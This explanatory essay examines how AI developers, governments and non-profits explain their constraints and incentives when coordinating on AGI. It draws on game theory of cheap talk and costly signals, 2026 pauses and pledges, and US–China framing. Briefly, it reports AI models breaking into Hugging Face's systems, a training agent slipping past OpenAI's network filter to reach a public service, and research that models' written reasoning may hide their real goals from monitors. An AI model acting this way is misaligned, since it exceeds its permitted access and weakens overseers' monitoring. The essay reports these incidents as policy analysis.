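# Explaining constraints and incentives across governments, companies and non-profits in AGI coordination

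## The actors, their constraints and what they need to explain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Organisations define the term differently, and official vocabulary also changes. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the US government renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Coordination on AGI means that these companies, governments and non-profit organisations adjust their conduct to one another to get a result that none of them can get alone, such as a shared test that every model must pass before release, or a slower pace of development.

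To coordinate, actors have to tell each other what limits they work under and what would change their behavior. A governance constraint is a limit on what an actor may do or say, and it can come from law, contract, a charter, funders, voters or the actor's own policy. An incentive mechanism is a set of rewards, penalties or conditions meant to make an actor choose what the group needs, such as a fine for releasing an untested model. Framing is the choice of words and comparisons used to present a matter, and it affects how listeners judge it. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues noted in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 workshop, that even "good AI" may mean different things in the West and in China.

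Such explanations became urgent in 2026, when AI systems began to take over work on their own successors and models under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave these two developments as his reasons for wanting a slower pace, although he thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023. By mid-September the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Each then had to say what it would do, and on what conditions, in terms the others could act on.

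### Whom each actor answers to

| | Companies | Governments | Non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to | Investors, boards, founders, sometimes a stated public purpose | Voters or a ruling party, legislatures, courts | Funders, boards, their own charters |
| Risk punishment for | Harm to users, unlawful agreements with rivals, breach of export rules, falling behind | A disaster on their watch, lost investment, a rival state's lead | Breach of confidence, careless or partisan findings |
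| Want from coordination | The same rules for every rival, outside checks, legal cover | Safety without loss of national advantage | Limits that hold, and a say in setting them |
| Must learn from the others | Whether rivals will match them; what governments will allow or require | How capable and dangerous the models are; what other states will do | What developers do behind closed doors; what governments will enforce |

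The first column leaves out a good deal about who controls these actors. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Delaware law requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects and against a stated purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect and remove a majority of the directors. But the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, through a single share with no economic rights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company until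 enough of them leave, and that they can overrule the trust with the employees' help. A rival or a ministry that receives a promise from Anthropic therefore has to work out who is making it and whether those people will still be in charge when it has to be kept.

OpenAI poses the same puzzle with a longer history. It began as a non-profit in 2015, moved to a "capped-profit" model a little over three years later, and became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. According to a Fortune (2026) article on a Harvard paper about AI companies' governance, only three companies have ever given the guardians of a mission power to override investors. One of those arrangements failed and another has already broken down once, so there is little evidence to support trusting a guardian's word.

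Developers face legal, regulatory and commercial pressure. OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death in cases which allege that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials examined its capabilities, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Developers that move slowly also lose out in the market. These pressures explain why the companies, according to experts who spoke to Nolan, want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs'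 safety pledges still don't solve*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

Requests of this kind are ambiguous because a company that sincerely wants a binding rule and one that wants protection from competitors can send the same letter to a legislature. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay written when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, attributes large companies' calls for regulation at least partly to the hope that friendly rules will secure their position and raise their competitors' costs. This outcome, in which rules are shaped to serve the firms they are meant to restrain, is called regulatory capture.

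Governments hold the legal power, but most use it cautiously. According to the same essay, states worry more about regulating too much than too little, because they fear innovation will go elsewhere, and no major jurisdiction had banned research on general AI. The US government also sent mixed signals in 2026. It spent the summer restricting individual models with few published rules, then gathered technology executives at the White House on September 29. Basu (2026) summarized the terms there in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Six firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Governments also need to explain their positions, since a developer could find evidence from those few months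 that Washington would back, tolerate or prosecute a joint slowdown.

Non-profits include third-party evaluators, watchdogs such as the Midas Project, and campaigners. Third-party evaluators, of which METR is the best known, are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. None of these groups can order a company to do anything. An evaluator's influence depends on access, which the developer grants, and on a reputation for independence, which too close a relationship with the developer would damage. Campaigners have even less leverage. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months and collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to each developer's lack of confidence that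 the others would follow.

### Why nobody slows down alone

That reason is an example of a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), three researchers then at OpenAI, applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They start from a race in which first place pays more than second. If one company cuts its spending on safety tests to move faster, it improves its expected place and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut too. Once all have cut, their places are roughly what they would have been if none had, but every company is building a riskier system. The companies may therefore all prefer a slower, safer race even though none wants to slow down alone.

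Other industries also hurry products to market without a collapse in safety. In pharmaceuticals, Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and market forces, which have made failures expensive for the firm that causes them. Those pressures are weaker in AI because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a regulator who cannot measure the risk may be too strict or too lax.

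In their analysis, whether a company cooperates depends on five things. The first is trust, meaning how likely it thinks the others are to cooperate. The rest are the gain if all cooperate, the loss if it cooperates and others do not, the advantage of defecting while others cooperate, and the damage if nobody cooperates. A company needs less trust to cooperate if it would lose little when others do not, and a great deal if a rival is close behind. Information can change any of the five. For example, a developer can offer evidence of its own intentions or correct a rival's mistaken belief about how dangerous the race is. A company that visibly trusts another also gives it grounds to reciprocate, so trust reinforces itself, as does distrust.

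Their model has limits, most of which they state themselves. It requires that whoever comes first gain at least a moderate advantage, but some economists find that late entrants often do better. It treats companies as if they cared only about profit, which the three do not believe. It also covers only a single round, and because repeated dealings make cooperation easier, it is probably too pessimistic in this respect. It is too optimistic in assuming that each company perfectly understands what the other does and says. Real agreements can be unclear, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept or broken them.

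Developers' actions in 2026 fit the analysis fairly well. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and Anthropic's conduct followed the same logic. In September it committed on its own to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which lets others observe its pace without requiring it to slow down, but it left common limits on that pace to joint action. A developer could slow down by itself, but Anthropic argues that this would change who leads and achieve little else.

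### One sentence and three listeners

Suppose that a frontier developer, Lab A, tells a rival, a government and an evaluator that "we would slow down if the others verifiably did". Real developers have made similar statements. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that outsiders could verify, provided that systems for verifying it existed. In 2018, OpenAI had promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Both promises depend on what someone else does, and both leave their central terms open.

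The rival, Lab B, has to decide whether to slow down too. It needs to know whether "the others" includes Lab B itself, developers in China, or a small company with a good model. It also needs to know what Lab A would stop doing, from what date, and who would notice if Lab A carried on. Noticing would be hard, because, as Anthropic concedes, training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Anthropic also acknowledges that whoever continues while the rest pause could take the lead. It says a credible pause must specify, among other things, what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Lab A's sentence specifies none of these, so Lab B cannot work out how much it would risk by slowing down first.

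A government hears a possible request and has to find out whether Lab A wants permission to talk to competitors, a public body to do the checking, a law that binds everyone, or negotiations abroad. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* asks for help with both domestic and international coordination, and his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation that includes speed limits on AI that improves itself. Before acting, officials would want to know whether Lab A would accept a law stricter than the company's draft, and how far a slowdown would set the country back relative to its rivals. They also need to judge whether the danger is as Lab A describes it, but Lab A holds much of the evidence.

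The word "verifiably" matters most to the evaluator, which must know what to measure. Slowing down could mean using less computing power, releasing models later, or keeping AI systems out of the research that produces the next model, and each would require different records. Amodei uses "pacing" differently, to mean that training continues but the company takes enough time to make models safe, and outside evaluators confirm it. An evaluator also has to settle how much of the company it may inspect, what it may publish, and whether Lab B will admit it on the same terms, because a finding about Lab A alone does not satisfy a condition about the other labs.

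### Three ways the sentence can fail

Lab A's listeners may understand the sentence and not believe it. Anthropic's offer met this reaction at once. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused the company of warning of catastrophe and then racing ahead anyway, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the offer a rhetorical play before its share sale; Outlook Business reported both. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made the related point that the author of Amodei's September essay leads the company that is currently winning the race. None of this proves insincerity, but the words alone are weak evidence either way, because a sincere leader and an insincere one could both have published them.

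A listener can trust a speaker completely and still misunderstand them. Anthropic had written that it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had taken the time to "advocate for a pause", with conditions attached, and had to presume which competitors Anthropic meant. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* stressed that Anthropic had not pledged to pause unilaterally. Both had the condition right, but a reader of the first could conclude that Anthropic was campaigning for a pause, and a reader of the second that it was refusing to go first. Amodei made Anthropic's position harder to interpret in November, when he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His statement can be reconciled with the June offer, but listeners have to work out for themselves that wanting the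 option of a pause differs from wanting to use it now.

The third failure is that Lab A cannot lawfully or safely send the message in a useful form. Lab A's public sentence alone probably carries little legal risk. Felstead explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the relevant US competition law, requires an agreement, and a company that decides for itself has made none. The risk rises when Lab B answers and the two start to settle terms, because a joint promise to hold back products resembles the restrictions on output that courts ordinarily condemn without hearing the justification. There is also a safety risk, because the evidence that would persuade Lab B or an evaluator, such as training plans or the details of a dangerous capability, could help a competitor or an attacker.

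Fixing one failure can make another worse. If Lab A spells out triggers, notices and penalties, Lab B will understand the offer better and have more reason to believe it. But according to Felstead, the same details would help a court establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

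## Why statements about one's own constraints are doubted

A developer that states a condition without triggers or penalties asks listeners to take its word. Economists call such a statement cheap talk because the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still carry information. A taxi driver believes a passenger who gives an address, because both want to arrive at the same place. If the two sides' interests are directly opposed, the listener learns nothing. Developers and governments fall in between, since both want to avoid a disaster but may disagree about who should bear the burden of avoiding it.

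In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when a speaker's and a listener's interests only partly align, the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The listener learns more when the two sides want more similar things. Their model explains why a government may reasonably discount a company's account of the rules it needs, even if nobody at the company is unusually dishonest.

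### What a biased company can get across

Suppose a company has studied its own models and knows how strict a rule public safety requires. Strictness runs from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (the strictest rule), and the government, which has not seen the evidence, considers every level equally likely to be the one required. The company makes a statement to the government, which then sets the rule. The government wants the rule to match what safety requires, while the company wants it 0.1 higher because the rule would burden its rivals. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the level it wants, so large misses are much worse than small ones. Both sides know about this 0.1 difference, called the company's bias.

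The government cannot believe an exact figure from a company. If it did, a company that knew the need was 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the rule it wanted. Once the government learned to subtract 0.1, the company would report 0.7, and so on.

A vaguer message can work. Suppose the company says only "low" or "high", and the government takes "low" to mean that the need is below some dividing point. The government sets the rule in the middle of the lower range if it hears "low", and in the middle of the upper range if it hears "high". The dividing point is stable only if a company whose evidence puts the need exactly there is indifferent between the two rules, so the rule it wants must lie halfway between them. If the company's bias is b, the dividing point is 0.5 − 2b, or 0.3 when b is 0.1. The government then sets the rule at 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A company that puts the need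 at 0.3 wants a rule of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each.

"Low" is credible because exaggerating would lead to a stricter rule than the company wants. A company that knows the need is 0.2 wants a rule of 0.3. The truthful message leads to a rule of 0.15, which is lower than it would like, but the false one leads to 0.65, which is much further from 0.3.

The government would learn more from more messages, but a bias of 0.1 allows only two. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at MIT, shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. A third message is possible only when the bias is below one twelfth, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the second range would have to be at least 1 longer than the first, so even two messages are impossible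 and nothing the company says is informative.

If the company wants 0.1 less than the need, perhaps because the rule would mostly burden the company itself, the dividing point moves to 0.7. "High" then means the need is between 0.7 and 1, and "low" means it is anywhere below 0.7. For the company that wanted more, "high" meant anything from 0.3 upward. In both cases, the message that suits the company's interest is the vaguer one.

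The company's bias hurts the company too. With no communication, the government's average squared error would be 0.083, and two messages reduce it to 0.031. The company's average loss is that error plus the square of its bias, or about 0.041. If it could commit to reporting the exact truth, its loss would fall to 0.01. Two messages are also the best case. Wolitzky points out that there is always another stable outcome, in which the government ignores every message and the company, knowing this, has no reason to choose its words carefully.

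### When the listener does not know which way the speaker leans

Governments rarely know a company's bias exactly. In *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, Morgan and Stocken (2003) studied investors who read a financial analyst's reports without knowing whether the analyst wants to inform them or has some other interest. They found that any doubt about the analyst's incentives rules out full communication, and that the analyst instead ranks stocks in broad categories, like those brokerages use. Under certain conditions, an analyst who shares the investors' interests can credibly convey bad news about a stock, but never good news, because an analyst who wants a high price would report good news too.

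This result is awkward for a company that sincerely wants strict rules. If a government suspects that the company gains from regulation, "strict rules are necessary" is the equivalent of good news, and the government will discount it even when it is true. The company can be more convincing when it argues that light rules are enough. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) notes that in Morgan and Stocken's model, an unbiased speaker can reveal the truth perfectly when it lies low enough on the scale.

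Requiring companies to declare their interests can backfire. In *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, Li and Madarasz (2008) found that in many situations both sides do better when the listener does not know the speaker's bias. This can happen in the worked case if the company is equally likely to want 0.1 too much or 0.1 too little, and the government does not know which. The company then switches from "low" to "high" at 0.4 if it wants more and at 0.6 if it wants less, and the government sets the rule at 0.26 or 0.74. The government's average squared error is 0.026, compared with 0.031 when it knows the direction of the bias. The company's own loss also falls, from 0.041 to 0.026. A company that wants more has less reason to exaggerate, because "high" now brings a rule of 0.74 instead of 0.65 and so overshoots by more.

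This advantage holds only if the bias is fairly small, and it may disappear when the listener can check facts. In a preliminary draft, *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, Li and Liu (2022) considered experts who can withhold what they know but cannot lie about it. In their model, disclosing the bias harms the listener if the bias is small and the expert is unlikely to know the truth, but it helps if the expert always knows the truth. Since frontier developers usually know a good deal about their own models, this suggests that a government should ask for a declaration of interests together with evidence it can check, because a declaration alone could leave it worse informed.

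### The regulatory-capture dispute of 2026

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked the US government to regulate companies like his own. He wrote that the dangers had been too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for detailed legislation, so Anthropic then supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. He thought the case for going further had become undeniable after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, exposed frontier models' risks to cybersecurity.

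Amodei based his proposal on aircraft regulation. If a developer trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, a qualified third party would have to test it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks, subject to protections against political favoritism.

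Critics answered that the rules would mainly protect Anthropic. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, compared the plan to makers of new drugs designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. He argued that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that a ten-person start-up could not staff complex compliance work. Sacks made the same charge in August, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Sacks expected models to wait in long queues for approval, as Americans do for driving licences at the DMV. He also expected the United States to fall behind China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints.

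Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the regulations it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or covered only the most capable models. He also said he wanted rules that leave room for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

His reply answers part of the charge. Miller's ten-person start-up would probably fall below a threshold based on computing power, so testing costs would not keep it out of the market. But a well-funded company that gives away a large model would cross the threshold and have to pay for the tests, perhaps with less revenue than a company that sells access. A regulator might also be stricter with it, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Exempting small firms therefore does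 not settle whether the rules would burden the rivals Anthropic has most reason to fear.

Kahn thought the critics took their argument too far. He accepted that large firms find it easier to comply with rules, but a rule can favor large firms somewhat and still be worth having. He noted that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them.

The quarrel had begun when the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense", but Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed it himself. Such silence is weak evidence. In Li and Liu's model, a listener who thinks they know the speaker's bias takes silence as concealment, and is badly misled if the speaker had nothing to reveal.

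Karpf's criticism is harder to answer with exemptions, because he accepts that Amodei believes what he says. Karpf thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern about AI, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. He argues that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, which wants the government to require others to do the testing and auditing it already does. He expects the company to revise the proposals if they get in its way. He would rather regulators use the powers they have, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold the industry liable.

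In the model's terms, Sacks and Karpf disagree about the direction of Anthropic's bias. Sacks thinks the company wants more regulation than the country needs, while Karpf thinks it wants gentler regulation than the government could impose. Karpf also doubts that anyone can read the September essay neutrally, because readers who already trust Amodei will see responsible leadership in it and those who don't will see salesmanship.

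### Evidence that could separate sincerity from self-interest

The timing of Anthropic's shift to supporting binding rules fits either explanation. Amodei says the evidence of danger became much stronger. But by 2026 Anthropic was also, as Karpf puts it, winning the race, and a company that wanted to protect a lead would have begun asking for binding rules at about the same time. Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's legislative proposals, as a sign that the company was serious, but a company seeking protection from competitors would pay for lobbying too.

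Anthropic's choices are better evidence of its sincerity when they would be harder for a self-interested company to make than for a sincere one. It could support a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, such as the stronger liability that Karpf favors, or accept a test that its own next model might fail. It could also oppose a rule that would hurt its competitors without making anyone safer. Morgan and Stocken's result implies that listeners who suspect a company of wanting too much regulation can believe it when it says that some regulation is unnecessary. Amodei's defense of open-weight models is only weak evidence of this kind, because he also wants rules to address the particular risks they bring. It might take years to get the strongest evidence, which is whether Anthropic still wants the same rules after it has lost its lead or a regulator has blocked one of its models.

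A government can also ask questions to which the company's bias is irrelevant. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and wants to sell one of them, but does not care which. The buyer can therefore believe the seller about which is better, and both gain because the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a developer that wants strict rules in general could give a credible answer about whether biological weapons or cyberattacks need attention first, but only if it is indifferent between the two. If it sells security software, its answer may reflect that business more than the danger.

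A government could also question several developers separately. Wolitzky describes a case in which two speakers both tell the truth because the listener will respond to any disagreement in a way that both dislike. For example, a government could ask Anthropic and a developer of open-weight models the same factual question, and threaten both with a long delay if their answers conflict. But the threatened response has to be worse for both than any other outcome, which Wolitzky concedes may be unrealistic. Companies that can talk beforehand may also agree on a convenient answer.

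A government can examine which parties a proposed rule covers, what compliance would cost each party, and how much risk the rule would remove, even if it never learns Anthropic's motives.

### Paying to be believed

A company that cannot persuade with words can try a costly signal, an act that listeners believe because an insincere actor would find it too expensive. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines cases where speakers can lie but face costs for doing so, for example through audits and penalties. These cases fall between two older kinds of model, one in which speakers can say anything and one in which they can withhold facts but not lie. Lying costs can make a large difference. Blume and colleagues cite a version of Crawford and Sobel's model in which these costs allow the speaker to reveal the whole truth, provided that the quantity being reported has no upper limit.

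CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The paper defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down, and it distinguishes four types.

| Type | When the sender pays | CSET's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models |
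| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens afterwards | Licensing and registration requirements, large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | In the future, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost depending on what it does | More interpretable models, work on industry standards |

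The brief counts as an instalment cost Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude, its chatbot, until another company had released a similarly capable product.

Sunk costs do not fit the definition neatly, because the sender incurs them whether or not it backs down. They are persuasive only if an insincere actor would not have thought them worthwhile.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, developed the theory of instalment and reducible costs and tested all four types of cost in experiments. All four made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. The experiments concerned signals in international relations, so they are indirect evidence about AI companies, but they give some reason to doubt that low-cost gestures will persuade a rival or a ministry. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments,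 and that officials who lack the technical context may misread what a company has done.

### OpenAI's pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had slowed some of its work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller runs and evaluations went ahead.

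OpenAI also introduced monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The company said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI would not bill customers for the monitoring.

The announcement combines several types of signal. The two lost weeks are a sunk cost. The monitoring is an instalment cost that lasts as long as OpenAI keeps the system running. OpenAI also tied its hands a little by publishing a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false. An employee or investigator could later reveal that staff had ignored the rule.

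OpenAI might have accepted all these losses even if it cared only about itself. Its models had just broken into another company's systems, and a second incident could have brought lawsuits and new restrictions. The pause is fairly good evidence that OpenAI took this danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that it would slow down to keep an agreement with its rivals, since nobody had offered it one.

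Anthropic did not respond with its own pause, saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A rival can evidently treat an expensive precaution as a sign that the other company's safeguards were worse, and then it has no reason to take the same precaution.

Outsiders could confirm little beyond the announcement. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause afterwards, so outsiders could not watch for it at the time. The length of the pause, the size of the paused run and the 20% estimate all come from the company. Customers can see whether OpenAI adds a charge for monitoring, but not whether it recovers the cost through its general prices. A late release would be equally consistent with a pause or ordinary technical problems.

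OpenAI's own knowledge is also limited. Its monitors rely partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, that found such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew about this risk and had designed its training to minimize it.

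OpenAI paused again in September, and its announcement named what had triggered the pause, what it covered and what would end it, which Lab A's sentence did not. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that on September 20 an agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and made further attempts to break its own defenses.

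In the September statement, OpenAI also admitted that the safety case it had relied on, an argument from evidence that the system was safe enough to run, had wrongly assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Listeners have more reason to believe bad news that a company volunteers about itself than good news, so OpenAI's account of the failure is more credible than its assurance that it has fixed the problem.

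The pause ended on October 1, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its conditions. Later that month, the company said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet at all during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). This could be a lasting sacrifice if live access improves training. The operator of the chatbot service may have a record of the agent's visit. But to verify that training had stopped, or that the internet connection stays off, an outsider would need the kind of access to OpenAI's systems that third-party evaluators seek.

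### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave outsiders more to check. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept more than four fifths of the improvement.

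The announcement came as fears grew that more autonomous AI could speed up hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot gave something up, because a model that is worse at attacking systems may also be less useful to customers who test their own defenses. But the sacrifice was probably small, and a company that wanted only to reassure foreign customers and governments might have made it. The decision is weak evidence against Sacks's prediction about China, since a Chinese developer limited its own model. It doesn't show whether Moonshot would accept a test that could block a release.

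Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account frank but noted that it appeared in a launch post and that nobody outside the company could check the figures until it published the weights. Moonshot published them on November 4, so anyone with enough computing power can now give the model a comparable test and see whether it scores about 81%. Moonshot must have known that a false figure would be easy to expose, which makes this claim more credible than anything OpenAI reported about its pauses.

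The 90.5% describes the model before the removal, and Moonshot did not publish that version. The released weights also don't show what material Moonshot removed, and people who download them could train the model further to restore some of the lost ability. Outsiders can therefore confirm how well the released model hacks, but not how much Moonshot gave up. A less scrupulous company could claim a larger sacrifice by inflating the score from before the removal.

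## Words and frames that change meaning between actors

Even a figure that anyone can check may mislead a listener who understands the words around it differently. Duettmann and colleagues collected examples of this at their 2018 workshop, organised by the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit. For each kind of actor, they listed "framing effects", ways that culture, incentives and political systems lead people to present the same matter differently.

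An American may define good AI as AI that complies with human rights, but the Chinese government understands human rights differently. Duettmann and colleagues suggested that anyone who wants China to take part should look for a definition that does not depend on individual rights. They thought Americans discuss even Chinese policy in market terms, when state-planning terms might explain it better, and that Chinese commentators may underestimate market forces in the United States. Military experts on both sides can win attention with slightly sensational translations, and each side's exaggerations then encourage the other's. Chinese listeners may think "safety" conflicts with efficiency. Americans often picture China as one closed actor with a single plan, although many agencies with different agendas are involved.

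These observations came from a workshop. Duettmann and colleagues had not surveyed the listeners they described, and they acknowledged that their own backgrounds were mostly Western.

Later evidence supports some of the list, which included a guess that dystopian films make Americans warier of AI than Asian consumers are. The difference in attitude is real, whether or not films explain it. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reported an Edelman survey in which 54% of people in China said they embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at China's two leading universities, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm.

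The claim about safety and efficiency looks weaker. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that Chinese officials treat governance and development as inseparable. In 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a plan to release AI's potential "while ensuring its safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness". Western researchers sometimes draw a sharper contrast. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment, treats people's safety and technological innovation as alternative aims of regulation and tests which attracts more support.

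The contrast between markets and state planning is also less accurate than it was. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point to an April 2025 law that promised private firms stronger protection, and to discussion in party journals of an "effective market and conditionally active government". An American who has learned to read Chinese policy purely as state planning could now underestimate the role of markets.

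### AGI

According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, the term AGI dates from 1997. It distinguished machines that could work across many domains from expert systems, which followed rules in a narrow one. OpenAI and other companies revived the term in the 2010s. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Press reports in December 2024 said that its agreement with Microsoft instead defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

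The two tests can give different answers. Suppose an OpenAI system did most paid work better than people, but competition kept its price close to its cost. It would be AGI under the charter, but it might never earn enough to count under the agreement. A less capable system that earned a lot from advertising could pass the agreement's financial test and fail the charter's. Microsoft, using the agreement, and a rival, using the charter, could then correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether AGI had arrived.

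The term AGI also changes meaning in translation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* explains that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests wide application more than a historic threshold. China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". An American official who reads that phrase in the Silicon Valley sense may see a state programme to build a decisive technology in what a Chinese official may see as a plan for versatile software.

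Chinese specialists also disagree with American ones about what AGI would require. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, believe AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. A language model that convinced people in San Francisco that AGI was close might not convince either of them, so the two countries would need to agree on what counts as evidence before they could use "close to AGI" as a trigger for joint action.

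Policies, like contracts, can depend on a definition. Officials in the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because they believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under President Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Transformer points out that the case for cutting off China's chip supply weakens if reaching AGI first would not settle the competition. A Chinese negotiator who had worked out what Washington feared in 2024 would have had to start again in 2025. Since September 2026, American officials have also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so a foreign reader can no longer tell from the term alone whether a US document concerns chatbots or machines far more capable than people.

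### Safety and security

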